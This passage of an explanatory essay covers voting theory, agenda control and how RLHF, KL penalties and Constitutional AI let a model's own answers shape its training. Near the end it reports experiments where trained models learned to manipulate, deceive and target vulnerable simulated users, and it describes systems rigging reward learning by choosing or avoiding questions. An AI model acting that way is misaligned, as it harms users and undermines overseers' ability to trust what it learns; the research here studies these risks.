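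Someone also has to choose the space of possible answers and how to measure distance in it. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube of embeddings and got similar results with other choices of space. Distance may be the harder choice, because an embedding could easily place opposite answers close together when they differ by only one word, such as "the council should approve the plan" and "the council should reject the plan".

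### Is any voting rule immune?

Several well-known rules are independent of clones. One is the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine used. Another is the single transferable vote (STV), which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to each voter's next choice. Berker and colleagues compare STV with plurality voting in an example with 12 voters, where a₁ and a₂ are clones:

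| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

Under plurality voting, b wins with four first places, but a₁ would win with five if a₂ were not an option. STV elects a₁ in both cases. When a₂ is an option, STV eliminates it first and transfers its two ballots to a₁.

However, nine of the 12 voters prefer a₂ to a₁. Independence of clones only concerns whether some clone wins, so a proposer can still influence which version of an idea the group adopts. Berker and colleagues study a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to pick the best set of clones and then the best option within it. Most of the clone-independent rules they examine fail this condition, but a variant of the Ranked Pairs rule satisfies it. They also give a procedure that converts any neutral rule into one that satisfies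 it.

Even these rules let other losing options affect the result. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, showed that almost every reasonable rule has this weakness. The theorem, as Dutta and colleagues set it out in a 1998 draft, applies to votes with at least three potential options. Voters rank them without ties and may have any combination of rankings. The rule must pick exactly one winner from any menu, using only how voters rank the options on that menu. Two further conditions then conflict:

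- Unanimity: if all voters have the same favourite on the menu, it wins.
- Candidate stability: if one losing option drops out of the full menu, the winner stays the same.

The only rules that satisfy both are dictatorships, in which the same voter's favourite always wins, at least when no more than one option is missing from the full menu.

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the cycle from the first section: three voters who rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. The group votes on a against b, and then on the winner against c. Voters who look ahead realise that a would lose to c in the second vote, while b would beat c. The first vote is in effect a choice between c and b, and b wins. If c drops out, a beats b and wins, so c changes the result even though it loses.

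The theorem was meant for politicians, who may withdraw to help an ally or stand to hurt a rival. But candidate stability is a condition on results alone, so it also applies when a proposer removes a losing policy from a list. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) explains that some non-dictatorial rules can satisfy both conditions if the candidates vote and each prefers herself to everyone else. This exception doesn't apply when the options are policies or pieces of text.

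The theorem doesn't establish how often removing a losing option changes the winner. Under a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, this can happen only if the full menu has no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner still beats every remaining option after a losing one is removed.

### Finding the right options to add or delete

A proposer who wants to exploit this weakness has to work out which changes to make. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) studied how much computation this takes. In their model, a chair knows how everyone ranks the options and tries to make a losing favourite the outright winner by adding or deleting other options.

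Under plurality voting, both kinds of control are possible but can be hard to plan. An extra option may take votes from the favourite's main rival but also from the favourite, and adding too many can let a third option win. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that finding the right set is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of options grows.

Some voting rules elect the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head to head. Adding options can never turn a loser into a Condorcet winner, because whatever beat it before still beats it. But adding options can stop the current winner from winning. If a new option beats the current winner but loses to another option, there may be no Condorcet winner left, and a tie-breaking rule will decide. Deleting options is effective and easy to plan, since the chair only has to delete every option that beats the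 one the chair prefers.

The hardness result gives little protection against an AI proposer. As Bartholdi and colleagues note, it concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem and doesn't show that any particular case is difficult. A proposer with 16 draft statements has only about 65,000 possible menus (2^16), which a computer can check quickly. The later study *Elections with Few Voters* finds that this kind of control can be easy when there are few voters, and the Habermas Machine's groups had about five members each. Knowing how people rank the options is harder, but a system that predicts their rankings already has an estimate.

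### What maximal lotteries fix

When majorities form a cycle, every option loses to some other option, so any single winner is open to complaint. Another approach is to choose at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Let m(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery gives each option x a probability p(x) such that, for every option y on the menu,

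Σ p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0.

On average, people don't prefer any fixed option to a random draw from the lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the lottery as the safest strategy in a game where two players each name an option and the player with the more popular option wins by the size of the majority. If there is a clear Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability.

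Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model's scores can't represent a cycle, because they always put the answers in a consistent order. Nash learning instead uses pairwise preferences to search for a policy whose answers people would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies the result as a maximal lottery.

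*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares standard training with training based on maximal lotteries, using preferences that form a cycle among three colours. After standard training, the model always named the same colour, and the choice of colour appeared arbitrary. After training based on maximal lotteries, it named each colour about a third of the time, which is close to the three-way tie that anonymity and neutrality require in a perfectly balanced cycle.

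Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities in a maximal lottery, though the original's probability may be split between it and the copy. The copy does just as well as the original against every other option, so it gives neither player a new way to win. In the example with a, b and c, the lottery picks b with or without the copy of c. It also picks b when the proposer adds the flawed copy of a, since b still beats every other option.

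The example of the Paris readers illustrates the method's strengths and limits. The table uses the percentages calculated above and treats the restaurants option as an exact copy of the food option.

| Menu | Highest average win rate | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| romance, art, food | romance | romance 40%, art 20%, food 40% |
| romance, art, food, restaurants | art | romance 40%, art 20%, food and restaurants 40% together |
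| romance, art | romance | romance 100% |
| art, food | art | art 100% |
| romance, food | food | food 100% |

A maximal lottery has drawbacks too. If 51% of people prefer one option to each of the others, the lottery always picks that option and the other 49% get nothing. Random choice may also work better for a chatbot, which answers the same question many times, than for a town that has to pass one budget.

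Nash learning exactly matches a maximal lottery only under certain conditions, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives as a single prompt, a finite list of possible answers and no regularisation. The usual regularisation penalises departures from the reference model, which makes the result depend on how often that model already writes each answer, so adding copies of an answer can again change the result.

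### Copies and missing options

Suppose a proposer wants the chatbot to write about art. Adding restaurants to the menu achieves this under the standard fit but not under a maximal lottery. Leaving out romance achieves it under both (fourth row of the table), raising art's probability in the lottery from 20% to 100%. Clone-independent rules such as STV and the Schulze method would also choose art from the menu without romance, because art beats food by 70% to 30%. Independence of clones protects against adding or removing an option only when a clone of it is also on the menu, and romance has no clone here.

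Of these methods, the weighted fit goes furthest towards accounting for missing options. Procaccia and colleagues show that it approximates what the standard fit would produce if the menu contained every possible answer. It does this by treating each missing answer as if people liked it as much as its nearest neighbour on the menu. This is reasonable if the neighbour is a paraphrase. But if the menu contains only art and food, the method treats every description of romantic Paris as if it were about art or food. More comparisons of art with food wouldn't correct the mistake, because they wouldn't measure the preference for romance over art that 70% of readers would have had.

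## What if the options come from the model being shaped?

When developers train a chatbot on human comparisons, people vote on answers that the chatbot wrote, and their votes change what it writes next. Its present habits therefore affect how much people can correct it. A typical round has four steps:

1. The policy (the model in training) writes two answers to a prompt. At the start, the policy is the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe this as a general language model with some extra training on good examples.
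2. People pick the answer they prefer. In the basic version they can't reject both.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices.
4. The policy writes many more answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and nobody has to read them.

Developers can then stop or collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this is one of many design choices. Either way, the policy is a proposer twice in each round, because it supplies the answers that people compare and the answers that the reward model scores.

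### Answers the model rarely writes

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to some question express a certain view. If developers independently draw two answers for raters to compare, there is about a 2% chance (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) that exactly one of them expresses that view. In 10,000 comparisons, this happens about 200 times. If the view appears in 0.1% of answers, it happens about 20 times. If the model never expresses the view, raters never get to compare it with another, even if developers add more raters.

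The update in step 4 has a similar problem. In the simplest case, with only two kinds of answer, the training signal in favour of the better one is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (its lead in score),

where p is how often the policy currently writes it. At p = 50% the first part is 0.25, and at p = 1% it is about 0.01, so the signal is 25 times weaker.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves something similar for reasoning tasks, where several solutions may be correct. Training is more likely to reinforce the correct solutions that the original model wrote often, and it raises their probability by more. So a rare solution can become rarer relative to the common ones even if it is just as good.

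The reward model helps a little because, as a neural network, it can score answers that nobody has compared, but these scores are extrapolations. Some methods skip the reward model and score an answer y as β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this score is undefined if the reference model never writes the answer and unreliable if it rarely does.

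Developers can also show people rare answers on purpose. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares two ways of picking pairs from a fixed list of answers. "Passive" sampling makes every pair equally likely, while "active" sampling pairs an answer from the current policy with one chosen at random from the rest of the list.

Suppose there are five possible answers, and the policy writes one of them 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If both answers in each comparison come from the policy, people compare a given rare answer with a different one about 2% of the time. This rises to about 26% with active sampling and 40% with passive sampling. But active sampling needs far fewer comparisons when the list of answers is long. For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons that Brodkey and colleagues need grows in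 proportion to m − 1 with active sampling and m(m − 1)/2 with passive sampling, where m is the number of answers. For 100 answers, these factors are 99 and 4,950.

Both methods need a list to draw from. Nobody has a list of every possible answer to an open question, so someone would first have to think of the missing answers.

### The model's habits set the yardstick

An answer's score also depends on what people compare it with. If some answers appear more often than others, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, weighted toward comparisons with the more common answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that showing an answer more often has the same effect as adding copies of it to the set of options.

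The following example uses a construction from one of their proofs. Each person values each answer between 0 and 1:

| Share of people | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The chance that someone picks x over y is 1/(1 + e^(−κd)), where d is how much more they value x and κ measures how reliably people pick what they value more. With κ = 5, people pick a over b 71% of the time. Both nearly always lose to c, but b beats c 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%, because the few people who love b reliably pick it over c.

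If all three answers appear equally often, answer a scores higher than answer b. But if c appears more than about 109 times as often as each of the others, b scores higher, even though people on average value a more than six times as much as b.

This does no harm if the model can learn to write c, which almost everyone likes best. But when the reference model hardly ever writes c and the penalty keeps the policy close to that model, the choice is mainly between a and b, and training favours b. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from this problem grows exponentially with κ.

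In this example, c is common in the comparisons but rare in the reference model's own answers. Such mismatches can easily occur when developers reuse comparisons. Xiao and colleagues trained their models on a public dataset from Anthropic, as did Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The example doesn't apply if the comparisons come from the reference model itself, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case can be then.

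"Distortion" measures the loss by dividing the average value people could get from the best allowed policy by the average value they get from the trained one. When the penalty plays no role, the worst-case distortion of standard training is at least about κ for large κ. For Nash learning, the method based on maximal lotteries, it is about κ/2. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each person makes only one comparison. If people pick their least valued answer over their most valued one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6, and Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average value.

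Nash learning keeps this guarantee however developers sample the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. But in the main version of the bound, if the rarest answer becomes ten times rarer, developers need about 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

If developers collect new comparisons after every round, the outputs used for comparison change as the model changes. In the earlier example about descriptions of Paris, most readers preferred romance to art, art to food, and food to romance. While the model mostly writes about art, romance has the best win rate against its usual output. Once it mostly writes about romance, food has the best win rate, and once it mostly writes about food, art does. Training could keep repeating this cycle without any reader changing their mind.

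Gölz and colleagues have a similar concern about Chatbot Arena. It shows people new and highly ranked models more often, so the current ranking affects the comparisons that determine the next ranking.

### Why equal scores don't give equal chances

Even perfect scores for every possible answer wouldn't make the whole process neutral, because of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

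Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

With r(y) as the score of answer y, raising π(y) slightly changes the training objective at a rate of

r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1].

At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving some probability from one answer to another would improve the result. Rearranging, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in its own derivation, gives

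π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

For any two answers *a* and *b*, the new odds of *a* over *b* are therefore the old odds multiplied by exp((score of *a* − score of *b*)/β). If the reference model writes *a* 90% of the time and *b* 10%, and their scores are equal, the trained model keeps the 90–10 split. Swapping *a* and *b* in every comparison swaps their scores but leaves the old odds unchanged, so the new odds don't swap either. This breaks neutrality in the same way as a rule that favours the incumbent.

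Answer b must score higher than a by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β, to become as likely as a. We can convert this difference into a share of people, because the reward model is built on the assumption that people prefer an answer that scores g higher with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The table gives the share that must prefer the rarer answer for the two to be equally likely.

| Old odds against the answer | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
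|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 50.5% | 55.5% | 90% |
| 999 to 1 | 51.7% | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 53.4% | 79.9% | 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an answer that starts with odds of 999 to 1 against it needs almost exactly a two-thirds majority, the same as the challenger in the first section.

Some developers may use the trained policy as the reference model for another round of training. If the scores stay the same, two rounds are equivalent to one round with half the β, so a more popular answer can gradually overcome low starting odds. But equally popular answers keep their original odds relative to each other, however many rounds there are.

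Training can't raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse", because the trained model doesn't reflect the preferences of people who favor that answer. To see how close real models come to this, they drew pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's odds between the two were often extremely lopsided, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

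They suspect length is partly responsible. A model builds an answer from many small pieces of text, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If each of 100 pieces is 10% less likely in one answer than in another, the whole answer is about 38,000 times less likely.

This is only weak evidence that models suppress opinions. People can express the same view in countless ways, and the probabilities of all those texts add up, so a model may often express the view even if each individual text is extremely unlikely.

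### Is the penalty worth its cost?

Developers accept this drawback because the penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reference model is a reasonable default in this respect because it at least writes fluent text.

Xiao and colleagues' own experiments support this defence. They replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that in theory the model would give each answer y in proportion to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward, regardless of the reference model. With two answers, this matches the shares of people who prefer each one. But OPT-1.3B trained this way produced gibberish, because the reward model had given some probability to the enormous number of meaningless texts. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely choices at each step, was more than 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training.

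Their solution was to use the new term only for answers that the reference model gives more than a minimum probability. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, compared with standard training. They didn't measure the match with people. The reference model's probabilities no longer set the odds among the accepted answers, but they still determine which answers are accepted, and a minimum probability that excludes gibberish may also exclude unusual opinions.

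Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty makes models' answers less varied. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does. They show that if a share p of people prefer one of two answers, standard training gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this raises the shares to the tenth power. If the model starts with even odds and 80% of people prefer one answer, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

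Others blame the pursuit of high scores. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score pushes a model towards a single answer, and that the penalty only resists this. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), variety keeps falling without the penalty, but the penalty preserves some of it if the original model is already capable. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also studies a loss of variety that the penalty can't have caused, because β is set to zero. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows that, with no penalty, a change in support from just under half to just over half can make a model switch from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

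These findings are compatible because the KL penalty both keeps the policy close to the reference model and rewards variety. When β is small, both effects are weak and the majority's favourite option dominates. A large β preserves variety, but it also keeps the options' probabilities close to the reference model's.

Slocum and colleagues therefore propose separate settings for the two jobs, with α for variety and β for closeness to the reference model. For example, suppose 80% of people prefer x to y, but the reference model writes x only 10% of the time:

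| Training | How often the trained model writes x |
|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 31% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 99.999% |
| Separate settings, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 76% |

The last row comes close to the actual 80–20 split. In their experiments, however, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between its standard value and 1, because text quality fell when α was too high. They also acknowledge that favouring the majority can be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their dataset, and much of this disagreement is probably random error, which a majority vote helps filter out.

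It is also unclear how often standard training makes a model's answers less varied than people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this depends on the scores, the reference model and the human answers used for comparison. The loss of neutrality is more certain, because when options score equally, training keeps the reference model's odds between them at any β above zero.

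### When a model also judges the answers

Some developers also use a language model to make the comparisons. Constitutional AI, for example, starts from a list of written principles, or "constitution". Conitzer and colleagues describe its two stages. In the first, a model repeatedly revises its own answers to fit principles drawn from the list, and the final versions become training examples. In the second, a judge model receives a prompt, some principles and two answers labelled A and B. The probabilities it assigns to choosing A or B become training data for the reward model.

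People still influence the result through the principles, but models write and compare the answers. A good judge can't make up for a narrow range of answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge clearly instructed to favour traditional values had little effect when few of the available answers were traditional.

The mix of comparisons also affects what the reward model learns. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a simple reward model can rank two near-copies wrongly even when it has only one principle to follow. If the size of its weights is limited, getting one comparison right can mean doing slightly worse on another, and common kinds of comparison can have more influence on the weights. If a model writes many pairs that differ in politeness and few that differ in honesty, the reward model may learn more about politeness, even if the constitution gives both equal importance.

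### When the answers change what people want

So far, people's preferences have stayed the same while the options changed, but a chatbot's answers can also change what people want. Someone who talks to a flattering chatbot for months may come to like flattery, and their later ratings would make the training look successful. Theorists call a learning process "riggable" if the learner can influence what it will learn in this way.

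Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that standard training methods can reward a system for changing people's preferences in ways those people wouldn't want. It is hard to decide which preferences should count. If the later ones count, the system is rewarded for making people easier to please, but if only the earlier ones count, it might resist changes that people would welcome, such as coming to enjoy harder books. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the goal and find that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

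In a follow-up, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others normally. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens with real people.

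This risk is greater when developers train on ratings from regular users than when they train on comparisons by paid raters, who judge answers to strangers' questions and usually have no long relationship with the model.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online discussion platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI system should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

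| | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Statements of principle | Answers to sensitive prompts |
| Who supplied the options | The organisers wrote the first statements, and participants added more | OpenAI |
| Who removed options | The organisers screened statements and merged similar ones | OpenAI chose the answers in advance |
| What participants could add | New statements | Explanations of their rankings |
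| What changed | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | The text of the Model Spec |

The Polis process gave participants more control over the options. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then selected statements with broad support across the two opinion groups Polis identified, and reworded them as instructions for an AI judge. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

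Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two scored about equally on language and math tests, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research.

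Participants had much more control over the principles than over the answers. In Constitutional AI, a model still writes the answers and another model applies the principles to them, so a principle has little effect if all the candidate answers satisfy it equally well.

OpenAI's participants judged actual answers, which are easier to evaluate than abstract principles. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drew up possible changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants could say in their written explanations that all the answers were bad, but OpenAI decided whether to change anything in response.

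Conitzer and colleagues mention that developers could also collect preferences by letting people write the answers they want. If developers only add these answers to the comparisons, the answers may still start at a disadvantage, because the reference model may rarely write anything like them. But if developers train the reference model on these answers before collecting any comparisons, they change the starting odds.

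## Can neutrality be defined without a fixed set of options?

The usual definition of neutrality applies only to a fixed list of options. To say whether a proposer is neutral, we need a definition that also covers options nobody has written down yet. There are at least five candidates, several of which first came up in an argument about search engines, when Google's critics asked for neutrality from a system whose purpose is to rank things.

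### The argument over search engines

Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. Phillips-Brown (2023) recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality* that Google changed its algorithm in June 2006 and Foundem fell from the top three results to being ranked in the 70s, although it stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. The Raffs began to campaign for "search neutrality", the principle that a search engine should rank pages by relevance alone.

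In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), Grimmelmann examined eight things that campaigners might mean by "search neutrality" and rejected all of them. In a 2011 blog post about the essay, he called equal treatment of all websites incoherent, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. He thought relevance was too vague for regulators to enforce, and that a rule to show only "good" results would decide for users what they may see. In *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012), he added that nobody can accuse Google of manipulating a ranking without some idea of what the unmanipulated ranking would be.

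Supporters of search neutrality agreed that it was hard to define. *Principles of Search Neutrality* accepts that the rules would be more complex than those for network operators, but argues that a bottleneck anywhere on the internet is a problem. According to *“Search Neutrality” and Network Neutrality* (2012), the law professor Frank Pasquale, a leading advocate, came to focus more on making search engines disclose what they do than on regulating their conduct.

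Regulators never adopted the general principle. *After Search Neutrality* explains that the US Federal Trade Commission rejected it in January 2013, when the agency closed its investigation of Google. In *Searching for harm or harming search?*, Renda (2015) thought that the European Commission had dropped it too. The EU later fined Google €2.42 billion, but only for favouring its own shopping service over competitors such as Foundem.

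### Treating every possible option equally

The most direct approach is to apply the renaming test to every option the proposer could offer. Let q(y) be the probability that the proposer offers option y. If renaming the options must never change these probabilities, then q(y) must be the same for every y, so the proposer must choose completely at random.

This rules out every kind of favouritism, but it also rules out any useful menu. A language model that builds texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces can produce about 10^470 different texts that are 100 pieces long, and almost all of them are gibberish. To be useful, a proposer has to favour some options over others, as a search engine does.

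We could let the proposer favor some options over others based only on people's preferences. A proposer who offers the ten options ranked first on the most ballots passes the renaming test, because swapping two names on every ballot also swaps them on the menu. But this requires ballots that cover every possible option, and a group with such ballots wouldn't need a menu.

Phillips-Brown calls a system neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in its results. A photocopier that won't copy banknotes isn't neutral, because protecting the currency is not part of its aim of copying. By this standard, a system that proposes options can discard gibberish and stay neutral, since gibberish doesn't serve the aim of offering people something they might want.

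However, Phillips-Brown argues that even a search engine can't fully meet this standard, because relevance has several dimensions. A curious child who searches for "hurricane" might find two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also covers an obscure hurricane and forest fires. The other briefly covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first page is more informative, while the second covers a better-known hurricane and a disaster more similar to hurricanes. Relevance alone doesn't determine how much each dimension should count, so ranking the pages requires some other value.

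He therefore separates two roles that outside values can play. They override relevance if they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one, which the EU found Google's financial interests had done. Search engines can avoid this, but they have to use outside values to supplement relevance when deciding between pages that relevance alone can't rank.

The same problem is harder for a proposer. Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* describes a search engine as an adviser that helps each user reach their own goals, but a menu has to serve a whole group, whose members may have conflicting goals. If one option delights a third of the group and another is tolerable to everyone, aiming to offer people something they want doesn't determine which option should get the last place on the menu.

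### Covering the options evenly

A less demanding definition requires the options on the menu to be spread evenly over the range of possibilities. This rules out menus full of near-copies and menus that leave out a large part of the range. The weighted fit for reward models, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, relies on the same idea. But a proposer can only spread options evenly after deciding how to describe them and how to measure the distance between them.

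Suppose a town wants to set a speed limit between 30 and 60 mph. The midpoint is 45 mph. But a car takes two minutes to cover a mile at 30 mph and one minute at 60 mph, so the midpoint in travel time is a minute and a half per mile, which is 40 mph. Someone who worries about crashes might instead measure the energy of a moving car. That energy grows with the square of the speed, which puts the midpoint at about 47 mph.

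| Measure | Midpoint (mph) | Four evenly spaced limits (mph) | Share of the range above 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per hour | 45 | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 50% |
| Minutes per mile | 40 | 30, 36, 45, 60 | 33% |
| Energy of the car | 47 | 30, 42, 52, 60 | 58% |

The choice of measure can decide the vote. Suppose the menu contains the two ends of the range, 30 and 60 mph, and the midpoint, so that the options are evenly spaced in the proposer's measure. Suppose also that the median resident wants 43 mph and everyone prefers the limit closest to their own ideal in miles per hour. A majority then prefers the midpoint to either end, so the town gets 45 mph if the proposer measured in miles per hour and 40 mph if in minutes per mile.

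Choosing a measure means taking a side when people care about different ones. Commuters may care about journey times and parents about crashes, so the proposer can't avoid taking a side by using whichever measure people care about.

Options that don't lie on a scale have the same problem. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and picks at random. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. If it draws from the six candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight.

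It isn't clear what counts as an option when AI writes the text. Procaccia and colleagues note that the option could be an answer, a question paired with an answer, or the model that wrote the answer. A set of options that is balanced across models may be very unbalanced across answers, since different models often write much the same thing.

### Getting the same outcome from every menu

Instead of judging how the menu looks, we could ask whether it affects the result. Let f(M, P) be the winner when people with preferences P vote on menu M. The proposer is neutral, in this sense, if

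f(M, P) = f(M′, P)

for any two menus M and M′ that the proposer might have offered. This definition rules out agenda-setting power altogether.

If the proposer might have offered any menu, no rule can meet the definition, because any option wins when it is the only one on the menu. A milder version requires only that removing a losing option never change the winner, but majority voting fails this too when majority preferences form a cycle. In the three-voter cycle from the first section, whichever option wins on the full menu would lose to one of the others if the proposer removed the third. A rule could avoid this only by not following majority voting on pairs, and May's theorem shows that it would then violate one of his four conditions.

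The definition can work if there is a Condorcet winner, every menu the proposer might have offered contains it, and the voting rule always elects it. But checking that a menu contains it requires knowing how people would judge the options left off the menu, including ones nobody has written.

It also isn't obvious that the outcome should always stay the same when options are added. If a proposer adds a compromise that everyone prefers to all the existing options, the result changes, and the group should welcome that.

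Somebody also has to decide which menus the proposer "might have offered". Peitler and Schlag raise a similar problem about an approach by Sprumont, in which the group's preferences can depend on a set of relevant outcomes specified in advance. They point out that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking this set. Similarly, a proposer could appear neutral by comparing the menu only with others that produce the same winner.

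### Keeping the proposer's leanings out

We could require that the menu not depend on what the proposer wants, much as judges step aside from cases in which they have a personal stake. A stricter rule would require that the menu not depend on what the proposer tends to write.

Grimmelmann discusses a strong and a weak form of this idea for search engines. The strong form forbids engineers to change the algorithm if they know which websites will gain or lose. The weak form prohibits only changes that favour Google at its competitors' expense. He thinks the strong form would be a mistake. DecorMyEyes, a dishonest seller of glasses, deliberately provoked furious reviews because the attention raised its position in Google's results. Google fixed this with a change aimed at websites like that one, which it could not have made without knowing whom the change would hurt. Similarly, an AI developer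 who notices that a model rarely writes answers reflecting traditional values cannot correct the problem without knowing which views will benefit.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of independence for an AI system that learns its goal while already acting on it. The goal is a reward function, R, which scores what happens. The system follows a policy, π, in an environment, μ, and its actions and observations form a history, h. A learning process specifies the probability of each reward function given the complete history, P(R | h).

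The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that the system's history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments.

The process is *unriggable* if the system's choices can't change what it learns on average. This means that the expected reward function,

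Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over histories and reward functions,

is the same for every policy, and this must remain true from any point partway through. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

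| What the parents would answer | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The same as each other, with banker and doctor equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Banker or doctor with equal chance, independently of each other | Yes | No |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", as the child knows | No | No |

If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact. If they answer independently, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the choice of parent makes no difference on average. But if the two would disagree, the career that counts as right depends on which parent the child asks, so the child can choose a career by choosing a parent. Even if asking the mother reduced the reward by 1 whatever the career, the child would still ask her, because that gives 9 instead of 1.

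A system can also rig the learning process by not asking a question. In one simulation, the process gave "banker" and "doctor" equal weight until the system asked a parent, and both parents would have said "doctor". The system learned to pursue the banker's reward without asking either parent. A proposer could do the same by leaving a question off the menu when the answer would be unwelcome.

Choosing which answers people compare is like choosing which parent to ask. In the earlier example about descriptions of Paris, a reward model would favour romance or art depending on which topics people compared. Ordinary training on human comparisons is generally influenceable because the scores depend on which answers the model writes. This is true even if the model does not try to exploit this dependence.

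Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell a system to maximise whatever reward function somebody will have written in an envelope an hour from now, the system could write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the function the envelope would have contained if we had never switched the system on, writing its own achieves nothing. For a proposer, this would mean learning from the choices people would have made if somebody else had chosen the options.

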